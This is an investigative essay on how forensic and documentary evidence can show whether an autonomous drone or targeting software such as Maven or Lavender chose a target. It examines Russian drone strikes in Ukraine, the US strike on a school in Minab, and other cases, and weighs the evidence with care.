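An examiner can investigate the first three by reading the code and by feeding recorded video to the drone's computer on a workbench. A trained recognition model can't be read like a list of rules, but the examiner can show it thousands of pictures and record how it labels them. A popular free model comes ready to label 80 kinds of object, including people and giraffes, so finding "person" on a drone's list may mean only that nobody deleted it. A custom list that includes artillery and fuel trucks is much stronger evidence.

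Answering the last question requires a flight log, which investigators may not get. In *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations*, Parmar and Chaudhary (2026) built a procedure for examining drones and tried it on a DJI Mavic 3 Classic, a common commercial quadcopter. The obstacles they list include encryption, proprietary file formats and memory that loses its contents without power. Mantas and Patsakis (2021) had already complained in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* that the field lacked tools and agreed procedures. These are problems with ordinary drones, and military ones are usually harder to examine.

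### What shows from the outside

Some signs of autonomy appear in flight, where video, radar or radio equipment can record them.

Kallenborn suggests measuring reaction speed. A person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to something unexpected, and the video link to a remote pilot adds a delay. If a drone turns toward a truck a tenth of a second after the truck leaves a barn, a pilot almost certainly did not make that decision. Ordinary video runs at about 30 frames a second, so a tenth of a second is three frames, just enough to measure. However, a pilot may have started the turn for another reason before the truck appeared. Only the response to a new target counts, because a drone following a truck that a person marked also corrects its course at machine speed. A slow response is weak evidence either way, since programmers may make the software wait for several clear frames before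 it acts.

The number of drones in an attack can also suggest autonomy, because a few people can't steer hundreds at once. But a crew can load a separate route into each drone before launch, as the organizers of drone light shows do, and a large unit may simply have many pilots. Investigators learn more from how the drones responded to events after launch. If twelve drones spread themselves over twelve vehicles that had parked only minutes before, they weren't following preset routes, but twelve pilots could have been steering them, so the next step is to look for the pilots' radio signals.

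Jamming can help show whether a drone was guiding itself. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal, so a drone that depends on the operator should drift, land or crash. If it still attacks, something on board was probably guiding it. Investigators first need to confirm that the jamming worked, preferably from a recording of the radio spectrum or the jammer's own log, because the drone may have been using a different frequency or a cable. It may also have been so close that momentum carried it into the target. Even if the drone was guiding itself, the operator may have marked the target before losing contact and left the rest to terminal guidance.

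### Messages, contracts and training

If a unit can also fly an autonomous weapon by hand, what the people who use such weapons say and write about them may be the only evidence of how the unit used it. Kallenborn mentions intercepted orders, published policies, and the doctrine and training that any army needs before it can use a new weapon.

Investigators need to ask operators follow-up questions, because an operator's description can leave unclear whether the weapon chose its own target. Martyshchenko's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it. Without the operator now"), published by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, includes interviews with Ukrainian troops who use AI on their drones. The headline describes full autonomy, but one soldier said that you may not even see the target while the AI sees it a kilometer away and guides toward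 it with a little box. That could describe a weapon that selects its own target or one that proposes a target for the pilot to accept. An interviewer could find out which by asking what the pilot pressed next, and what happened if he pressed nothing.

Procurement records can show what a government wanted and when. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons") reports that in 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told the defense ministry about talks with an AI developer's team on a guidance system for small piloted drones. It also traces patents for automatically recognizing military equipment to a researcher at a Moscow institute. Such records are good evidence that the ministry knew about the work, but weak evidence that a weapon chose its own target in any particular attack, because projects fail and "guidance"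 may mean only terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target a person has already picked.

Training material may be better evidence. A manual that explains when to switch the drone from manual to automatic search shows that both modes existed, that someone had to choose between them, and what crews had learned about mistakes. Instructors may teach a feature that nobody uses at the front, so investigators would want to question someone who took the course and then flew the weapon.

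### Ukraine's teardown of the V2U

In June 2025 the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine published details of the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use around Sumy in northeastern Ukraine. The agency described the drone's key feature as an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* give further details of the parts.

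| Part | Probable use | Bearing on who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module | Processing the camera picture | Selecting targets by sight needs something like it, but so do image-based navigation and terminal guidance |
| 128-gigabyte drive | Holding pictures of the terrain to compare with the camera's view | Navigation only |
| Downward-facing laser rangefinder | Possibly matching the shape of the ground | Navigation only |
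| Single GPS module | Limited satellite navigation | None |
| Modem-router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator | Exchanging data over the phone network | Might let an operator watch or intervene |

Most of this list is evidence that the V2U can navigate without satellites. Yet the agency stated as fact that the drone selects targets, while writing only that it was "likely" navigating by images, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*. The agency may have had software or flight recordings that it did not publish, but the parts alone justify more confidence in the drone's navigation than in its target selection. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies, including the German firm Helsing and the American firm Skydio, build defense systems around the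 same family of computers.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. One main reason is that Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it. But the drone's reported mobile modem could carry video to an operator and commands back, and Calibre Defence also lists a radio relay among the parts. Perhaps the analysts examined different versions of the drone, or the modem only sent the drone's position. The accounts also differ on the computer's circuit board, which is a Leetop A203 in most and an A603 in Long War Journal. A photograph of the label would show which is right.

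The SIM card could help resolve this. It came from a Ukrainian company, so Ukrainian investigators could ask that company when the card connected and how much data it sent and received. A steady upload large enough for live video, right up to the strike, would suggest somebody was watching. A few kilobytes every minute would fit a drone that reported its position but otherwise flew on its own.

CSIS also followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers. It describes V2Us flying through jammed areas, selecting targets independently and using visual markings to stay in groups. The markings make sense only if the drones watch one another, which suggests that they had no dependable radio link. But flying in formation is a form of navigation, so it doesn't show that the drones choose their own targets. The reports of independent selection are more relevant, but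 a soldier on the ground can rarely tell whether a drone or its pilot chose him as a target. Overall, CSIS's judgment that the V2U "likely" selects its own targets seems right to me for the type, but it would be too strong for any single strike without data from that drone.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian military investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times investigation.

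This is the best-documented claim so far, because the investigators recovered software as well as hardware. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone carried a Jetson Orin module with no encryption and that its object-recognition code was still readable. From the code, an examiner can establish what the program was looking for and what it did when it found it, which nobody could learn from the V2U's list of parts. Finding similar code in several wrecks would also make it unlikely that the code was an abandoned experiment left on one drone.

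The code shows what the drone could do on any flight, but establishing what it did on this one would take a log or evidence that it had no control link. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an obvious interest in the conclusion, so it would help if it gave an independent laboratory a copy of the files. The headline also simplifies the event. According to Tu.no, the drone was heading for the gas station, and the three people died because it missed.

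If the developers had trained the program to look for gas stations, somebody decided in advance that gas stations were targets, and investigators can try to identify that person. If the program was looking for military trucks and mistook something on the forecourt for one, the case is closer to that of the tractor mistaken for a tank.

Officials on both sides have since talked as if the matter were settled. In September, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine, that both the V2U and a new version of a drone called the Molniya were autonomous, and that Russian systems could recognize a soldier by his weapon. In *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies"), written for the Russian state outlet RT, Skubei (2026) quoted experts who proudly agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because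 Ukraine gains by warning its allies and Russia gains by boasting, whereas an admission usually carries weight because it hurts the person who makes it. Kallenborn warned in 2021 that a machine could mistake a farmer's rake for a gun. If Beskrestnov is right that Russian systems recognize soldiers by their weapons, investigators can check whether a civilian who was killed was carrying something that resembled one.

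### Combining the evidence

Investigators can combine several weak signs using the odds rule, multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio for each sign. In an invented case, a drone hits a delivery truck. Units in the area fly this model by hand nine times out of ten, so the starting odds that the drone chose its own target are 1 to 9.

The wreck contains an AI computer. Investigators judge this three times as probable if the drone was autonomous as if it was hand-flown. The ratio is not higher because some hand-flown drones also have such computers, for navigation or terminal guidance. Soldiers nearby report that they had switched on a jammer and the drone attacked anyway. Investigators estimate that an autonomous drone would continue its attack in 90% of such cases and a hand-flown one in 18%, a ratio of 5.

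1/9 × 3 × 5 = 15/9, or about 62%

Then a captured operator explains that pilots in this unit can mark a vehicle, and the drone will then follow it without a signal. If the pilot could have marked the truck before the jamming started, many hand-flown drones would also carry on after losing their signal. The investigators raise their estimate of how often a hand-flown drone would do this from 18% to 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

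1/9 × 3 × 1.5 = 4.5/9, or about 33%

The evidence from the wreck is the same, but one fact about how the drone works has changed the finding from probably autonomous to probably not autonomous. The two pieces of evidence also overlap, because a computer that can run image recognition can also keep a drone on a truck that a pilot has marked. Finding the computer therefore makes the pilot's mark a more likely explanation for what happened after the jamming.

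Investigators can get the higher ratio back by establishing the order of events. If the truck was still behind a warehouse when the jammer came on, the pilot can't have marked it. A timestamp from the jammer and footage from a security camera on the warehouse might be enough to show this, and they are probably easier to obtain than the drone's software.

The result depends just as much on the starting odds, meaning how often units in the area used the automatic mode. If they had used it half the time, the same evidence would have given a probability of 94% with the higher ratio and 82% with the lower one. Nobody outside the armies in Ukraine has a reliable figure for how often crews use such modes.

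### What stays out of reach

Encryption can leave an examiner with a complete copy of the drone's memory and no way to read it. The key may have been in a chip that erased itself, or kept only at the control station. Examiners can still study the radio, the camera and the computer, but they lose the code and the log, which were the best evidence. They also can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, since armies have good reason to encrypt their drones whether a person or software chooses the targets.

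A loitering munition that works properly destroys its own computer when it explodes. The drones that investigators recover whole have mostly crashed, run out of power or been shot down, so the drone they examine is often not the one that killed people. If the serial numbers are close and the software is the same, investigators can use the recovered drone to draw conclusions about the one that exploded. They should say that they are doing this, because the drones that fail may be running older software, or may have failed because of the very feature under investigation.

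It is hardest to tell whether a drone chose its own target when that depends on a setting the crew changed before launch. Suppose the code contains both a manual and an automatic mode, and the drone holds the setting only in memory that is erased when it loses power. If a pilot controlled one drone and another with identical hardware and code flew alone, examining the wrecks could not show which was which. Recovering another drone from the same unit wouldn't help, because its crew chose its setting separately. The evidence would have to come from the control station, a witness, or a log that nobody could alter without being detected.

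If the mode remains unknown, investigators can set out what would follow from each possibility. Either a pilot saw the truck and attacked it, or a crew sent out a weapon that would choose its own target on a road civilians were using. The second possibility does not excuse the crew. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at Exeter, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders answer for the weapons they use, with or without human supervision, and that the debate over whether a robot had killed someone in Libya was a distraction from whether the drones could be used lawfully there. His argument is persuasive for commanders and states, but it helps less in a case against an individual pilot, whose guilt may depend on having seen who was in the truck.

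## Finding out whether software helped to choose the target

A decision-support system leaves no trace where the weapon lands, so investigators have to reconstruct what people did at screens far away. The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, is the case with the most public evidence. Outsiders now know whose missile hit the school and the names of nearly all the dead, but much less about what the software did.

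### From a database entry to an approved strike

Fixed sites such as naval bases usually enter the targeting process through a database. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main one, MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

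Staff at a regional command then turn the entry into a proposed target. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, US doctrine requires them to confirm that the site is a lawful military objective, using current data from every kind of source, rather than accept a label they have inherited. A military lawyer reviews the proposal and a commander approves it. Staff can also request target vetting, an optional check of the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

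Maven Smart System sits between the database and the commander, and its name is easily confused with "Maven". CSIS uses "Maven" for a Pentagon program that includes image-recognition software, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform, run by Palantir, that combines the software's detections with many other feeds. A report that "Maven picked the school" could therefore mean that the software misread a satellite picture or that the platform passed on an old database entry. Investigators would need different records to establish each.

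| Stage | How an error can get in | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | A site changes use and nobody updates its label | The entry's edit history |
| Image recognition | The program marks a civilian object as military | The picture, the mark, and the name of the analyst who accepted it |
| Combining sources | A correction sits in a system that the platform does not read | A list of the connected databases |
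| Recommendation | The platform ranks a site highly without showing the age of the data | The ranked list as staff saw it |
| Approval | Staff trust the recommendation and skip checks | Approval times, vetting requests and legal reviews |

Image recognition can also introduce errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures don't cover cases where a building's wrong label came from a database. The software then repeats someone else's mistake and can make it look more reliable, because an officer who might question the age of a label in an old database may take the same label for a new finding when it appears in a ranked list on a modern screen.

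### What outsiders established about Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and still stood within the base's outer wall. Just Security reports that satellite images show the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up and the watchtowers came down. Three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had also been visible online for years.

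Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Guard's naval facility next door on the same day. The video does not show a missile hitting the school, so that link depends on other evidence. Experts who examined pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk, which only the United States fires in this war. The Associated Press found from satellite images that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Anyone arguing that another weapon destroyed the school would have to explain how it landed in the middle of an American attack on the same compound.

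Nobody outside the US military has established how many missiles hit the school. Just Security counts three, the UN mission reported two, and the Associated Press could not verify a number. The sequence matters because an operator who saw the result of the first missile might have had time to stop the next, unless the military had programmed all of them in advance.

Accounts also differ on when the school called parents. Just Security reports that the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents after the first missile hit. The Associated Press found that teachers began calling earlier, after news that bombs had started falling on Tehran at around 9:40. One father collected his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Both accounts could be right if the school called twice, and the phone company's records might show whether it did.

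Iranian state media soon gave a death toll of 168 but published no list of names. Airwars spent months working through open sources and identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It put the full toll at between 157 and 168. A list of names is better evidence than a total because anyone can check it person by person. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. If it took those figures from Airwars, they do not independently confirm the count.

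President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. About four months after the strike he said, "I don't think it was us", but also said he had not read the Pentagon's report. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that by then Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Cooper's statement deserves more weight than the president's because Cooper had access to the inquiry and his admission damaged his own command.

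### The label and the missing note

The preliminary US inquiry blamed old data. According to Just Security, the DIA's entry still marked the school as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used it to create the coordinates without checking it against current images.

According to The Decoder, a US government analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Both accounts relied at least partly on unnamed officials, who may have been the same people.

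It is still unclear whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Some former officials blame cuts to the Pentagon's work on protecting civilians. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said the cuts stopped the center from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not attack. He also said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. The cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in 2025 or 2026, but the 2019 note went astray years earlier.

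### Which war crime the UN mission named

In report A/HRC/63/61, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. In other words, somebody aimed the missile at the building it hit, but that does not establish that the person knew it was a school.

Press accounts differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone and Shalev both quote the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The UN's own news service used almost the same words, in a text republished as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes a different crime, "making a civilian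 object the object of an attack". The mission may have named both, but there is stronger evidence that it named the indiscriminate attack.

The choice affects what a prosecutor would have to prove. A charge of directing an attack at a civilian object raises the question whether anyone knew the building was civilian. A charge of indiscriminate attack fits better if forces fired without doing enough to find out.

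The mission also said that US forces had acted recklessly, according to a Reuters report published by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The UN's news service stressed that the school was "clearly identifiable", which suggests how an outside body could reach that view. If any recent image would have shown a playground, a force that fired without looking at a recent image took a serious risk. An outside body can reason this way without evidence about software. The mission had little chance of getting such evidence, because it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

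The same reasoning is weaker against a named officer, who may have seen only a list with a military label on it. Before the mission reported, Just Security argued that a mistake in which nobody in the chain knew about the school falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law as more realistic, because a prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The prosecutor would still have to tie the failure to one person.

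### How the account of AI's part changed

In early March, much of the speculation was about Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. Week in Worcester, a local news site, quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer who said the department had brought a Claude-based system into many core operational decisions. Defense One (2026) objected that this misdescribed Claude's role at Central Command, where it was one component of Maven Smart System. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part, contrary to the first accounts.

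The Decoder still repeated an earlier claim that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS gives a similar number for the targets that the whole Maven Smart System helped to strike in the first 24 hours. As the figure passed from article to article, writers may have begun attributing the platform's total to Claude, which is only one part of it.

By mid-March, the main explanation was human error with old data. According to Just Security, officials told reporters that a fault in an AI targeting tool was an unlikely cause. But Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* argued that Maven must have been involved in the school strike, because nobody would say whether it was and officials would have denied it if it wasn't.

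That argument fails because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so its silence about a strike is about equally likely whether or not the strike used AI. Hudson (2026) wrote in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it very likely supported the Minab strike too. But Maven also supported thousands of strikes that hit what they were supposed to hit, so its likely use in the Minab strike is little evidence that it caused the error.

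More specific evidence came in September, when Bloomberg reported what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had said. EconoTimes summarizes their account:

- Military records still labeled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
- Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.
- Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
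- The system cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.
- Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

This is compatible with what officials said in March. They may have been denying that a program had misread an image, while in the September account the software passed on a wrong label. The software did not originate the mistake about the school in either version.

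Some headlines left out that distinction. A French site's headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributed the strike to Palantir's AI, but the article reported that overuse of Maven had contributed, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. The Iranian state media report, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), emphasized that officials had known within hours that the US military was responsible.

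David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on October 23 that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and it is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which did not say that the software had ordered or launched anything. His assessment doesn't establish how much that person checked.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept in November that Maven was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The statement does not address whether Maven recommended the school as a target. Palantir might be able to help establish this because it knows how the platform stores recommendations.

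The Pentagon's own report is the obvious place to look for the answer. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the report was nearly finished, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. It does not appear to have come out since. Bloomberg's account is therefore still a leak, and outsiders cannot check its sources' names or documents.

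### What it would take to show that software caused the strike

Even if Bloomberg's sources are right in every detail, investigators would still have to establish that the missile would not have hit the school that morning without the software.

There are good reasons to doubt that software helped to choose the target. The wrong label was in the DIA's database, where planners could have found it without Maven. Armies also made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

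A calculation shows how strong the evidence would need to be. Suppose 100 buildings have equally outdated labels. Without the software, planners would have put 60 of them on the strike list, and with it they put 80 on the list. If the software never led planners to drop a building they would otherwise have struck, 20 of the 80 are on the list because of it.

(80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%

For any one of those 80 buildings, there is a 25% chance that it was wrongly listed because of the software. That does not meet the balance-of-probabilities standard, although the software clearly did harm overall. The chance would pass 50% only if the software more than doubled the number of wrongly listed buildings. Nobody has published real figures of this kind for Maven.

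The software's speed could have mattered more than the building's label. If the building ranked below the first hundred or so targets, older methods, which are a tenth as fast, would not have reached it on February 28. A day's delay could have saved almost everyone, because Iran ordered schools across the country to close at 10:15 that morning. But planners normally prepare strikes on fixed bases well before a war begins, and a naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz may have been high on any list. Investigators could use the ranked list and its date to judge whether speed made the difference.

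If the military saved the software version and the data from before the strike, investigators with access to the system could test much of this by rerunning the search and changing one thing at a time. If the school disappeared from the recommendations once they corrected its label, the wrong label had caused the software to recommend it. If the school remained, something else in the system was marking it as military, which would be the software's own error. They should repeat each run several times, because a system that includes a language model may give different answers to the same input.

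The claim that staff relied too much on Maven also needs a comparison. Investigators could measure how long officers spent on sites that Maven recommended and on sites that people proposed, and how often each kind of site went to vetting. If officers checked both equally little, the problem was haste, not trust in the machine. Critics at a Washington hearing in September raised the possibility of haste, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

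It is harder to treat a safeguard that was never built as a cause. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might have flagged the school. Anyone who says its absence caused the strike is criticizing the people who decided what the system should do, and the evidence would be in design documents and contracts.

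### A vehicle in Barisha

In Minab, software probably passed on a human error. A strike in Syria seven years earlier looks almost like the reverse, although the evidence is thinner.

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. A farm laborer named Barakat was riding home with two friends about 300 meters away when American helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand, he told the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

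Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, presents Manson's account alongside Barakat's. Most American cameras and sensors were trained on the compound. Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

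According to this account, people had overlooked the vehicle, so there is a stronger case than at Minab that the attack would not have happened without the software. But the software seems to have made no mistake, because there was a vehicle. The mistake was treating the people inside it as a threat, and the published account does not attribute that judgment to the software.

Several things could still weaken the account. Observers might have noticed the vehicle a minute later without help. Investigators also need to confirm that Manson and Barakat describe the same vehicle. A recording of the night would show this if it included the time of the detection, the position and the commander's order. All the evidence for Maven's role comes from one book, written years afterward.

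### A strike in Iraq that the military could not classify

In February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning programs had helped to identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

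When reporters asked in 2026 whether AI had been the source of the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports both statements. The second removes most of the first's value as evidence. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology behind the choice of target, so they would contain no indication of AI even if it had been used.

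Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argued in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. A simple remedy would be to have the targeting system record in each strike's file which programs contributed. Without that record, even an honest inquiry years later may be unable to tell whether AI was used.

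### What insiders described in Gaza

The public evidence about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes mostly from people who used it. The Gospel uses machine learning to help produce possible targets, and did so quickly enough that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender identifies people as possible militants. According to Airwars, it had at one stage marked 37,000 potential targets based on apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding no value "apart from being a stamp of approval".

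In 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts made their own checks.

Testimony like this can establish how people treated the recommendations in practice, which craters and satellite images cannot show. A written policy may require a careful review of each name, but only someone who was in the room knows whether the review took an hour or 20 seconds. If several sources independently describe the same routine, that is strong evidence that it existed.

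It is much weaker evidence about any one attack. The source quoted above described a usual way of working, and the list of 37,000 names is not a list of people Israel killed. To connect the software to a particular bombed apartment, an investigator would need to know that Lavender had marked someone who lived there and that officers approved the strike for that reason. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders also cannot judge what each one was in a position to see.

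The dispute is partly about whether to call the software a database or a recommendation system. A program that cross-references intelligence and gives each person a score is a database, but its output looks very much like a recommendation. It matters more whether officers relied on that output, and the times at which they opened and approved each name would settle this. If most approvals came within seconds, officers would have had little time to assess the names themselves, whatever the military called the software.

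### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Another approach is to look for a pattern across strikes rather than investigate each one. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, which had records of alleged US strikes there going back to 2007, compared the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny cites the numbers from The Intercept.

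| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average toll per strike.

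The change in the share of strikes that hurt civilians is uncertain because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the reported one about one time in four.

The authors acknowledge that several other things changed at about the same time. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The new rules were looser and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the casualties from each one.

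Maven could also have raised the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But there is reason to doubt that it had much influence at first. Manson reports that the earliest models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. She does not give those figures for Somalia, and the models may have done better there because the developers had trained the first ones on drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

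Airwars could learn more from its records by splitting the earlier period, because the looser rules took effect months before Maven was introduced. If strikes and deaths had already risen sharply by the autumn of 2017, the rules are the better explanation. If they rose sharply only in 2018, the case that Maven contributed would be stronger, though other changes that year could also explain the rise. A comparison with a country where the rules changed but Maven was not used would also help.

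The title of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gets the order of events right but suggests that AI caused the rise in deaths. The subtitle claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. The data do not show that Maven increased harm, and a study of this kind could not show this until the Pentagon disclosed which strikes had used Maven.

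### When a strike becomes an "AI incident"

Several organizations keep databases of harm involving AI, which researchers and lawmakers use to see what goes wrong and how often. The entries are based on press reports, so they can be no more reliable than those reports.

The Barisha strike now has such an entry, Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. The word "preceded" is well chosen because it gives only the order of events. The entry also notes that policy changes contributed to the rise in deaths in Somalia. But it adds no evidence, because it repeats the article by Airwars and The Intercept, which took its account of Maven's role from Manson's book.

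An early label can soon prove wrong, as the Minab case shows. In the first week of March, the only basis for filing it as an AI incident was the claims about Claude. Two weeks later, the entry would have needed to say that people had used old data and that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. Nobody reported that Maven had recommended the site until September. That report does not make the early label correct, because the claims behind it were about different software and a different reason for blaming it.

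A useful database entry would therefore give the date of each claim, the role it attributes to the software and the kind of evidence behind it. "Maven supported this strike", "Maven recommended this building" and "the strike would not have happened without Maven" are separate claims, and for Minab the public evidence becomes weaker from one to the next. A database of every harmful strike that Maven supported would include nearly every American strike in Iran that killed a civilian. Its total would measure how destructive the war was, and readers would learn almost nothing about the software from it.

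## Getting the records that only the attacker holds

Investigators of the Minab strike have satellite images, missile fragments and a list of 157 names. To find out what the software did, they would need a few entries from computer systems that the US military and its contractors control.

### What the records are and who has them

| Record | What it would help to establish | Who probably has it |
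|---|---|---|
| Images, radar tracks and intercepts the software worked from | Whether something at the site looked like a target | The unit that flew the sensor, or the headquarters that stored the feed |
| Software version and settings | Which program ran, and in which mode | The unit for settings, the contractor for versions |
| Recommendation, rank and confidence score | Whether the software proposed this target, and how strongly | Headquarters |
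| What the operator's screen displayed, and for how long | What that person could have known | The drone's control station, or headquarters |
| Approvals, vetting requests and legal reviews | Who decided, and when | Headquarters |
| Chat messages and radio recordings | Doubts people raised, and the answers they got | The unit and headquarters |
| Later edits to any of these | Whether somebody changed the file after the strike | Whoever runs the database |
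| Test results and earlier error reports | Whether people knew the software made this kind of mistake | The contractor and the office that bought the system |

For an autonomous weapon, the most important records are the settings at launch: the mode, the area it could search, the kinds of object it could attack and how long it could fly. A control station can store these settings even when the weapon destroys itself. For a decision-support system such as Lavender, the most informative record may be the time between a recommendation and its approval.

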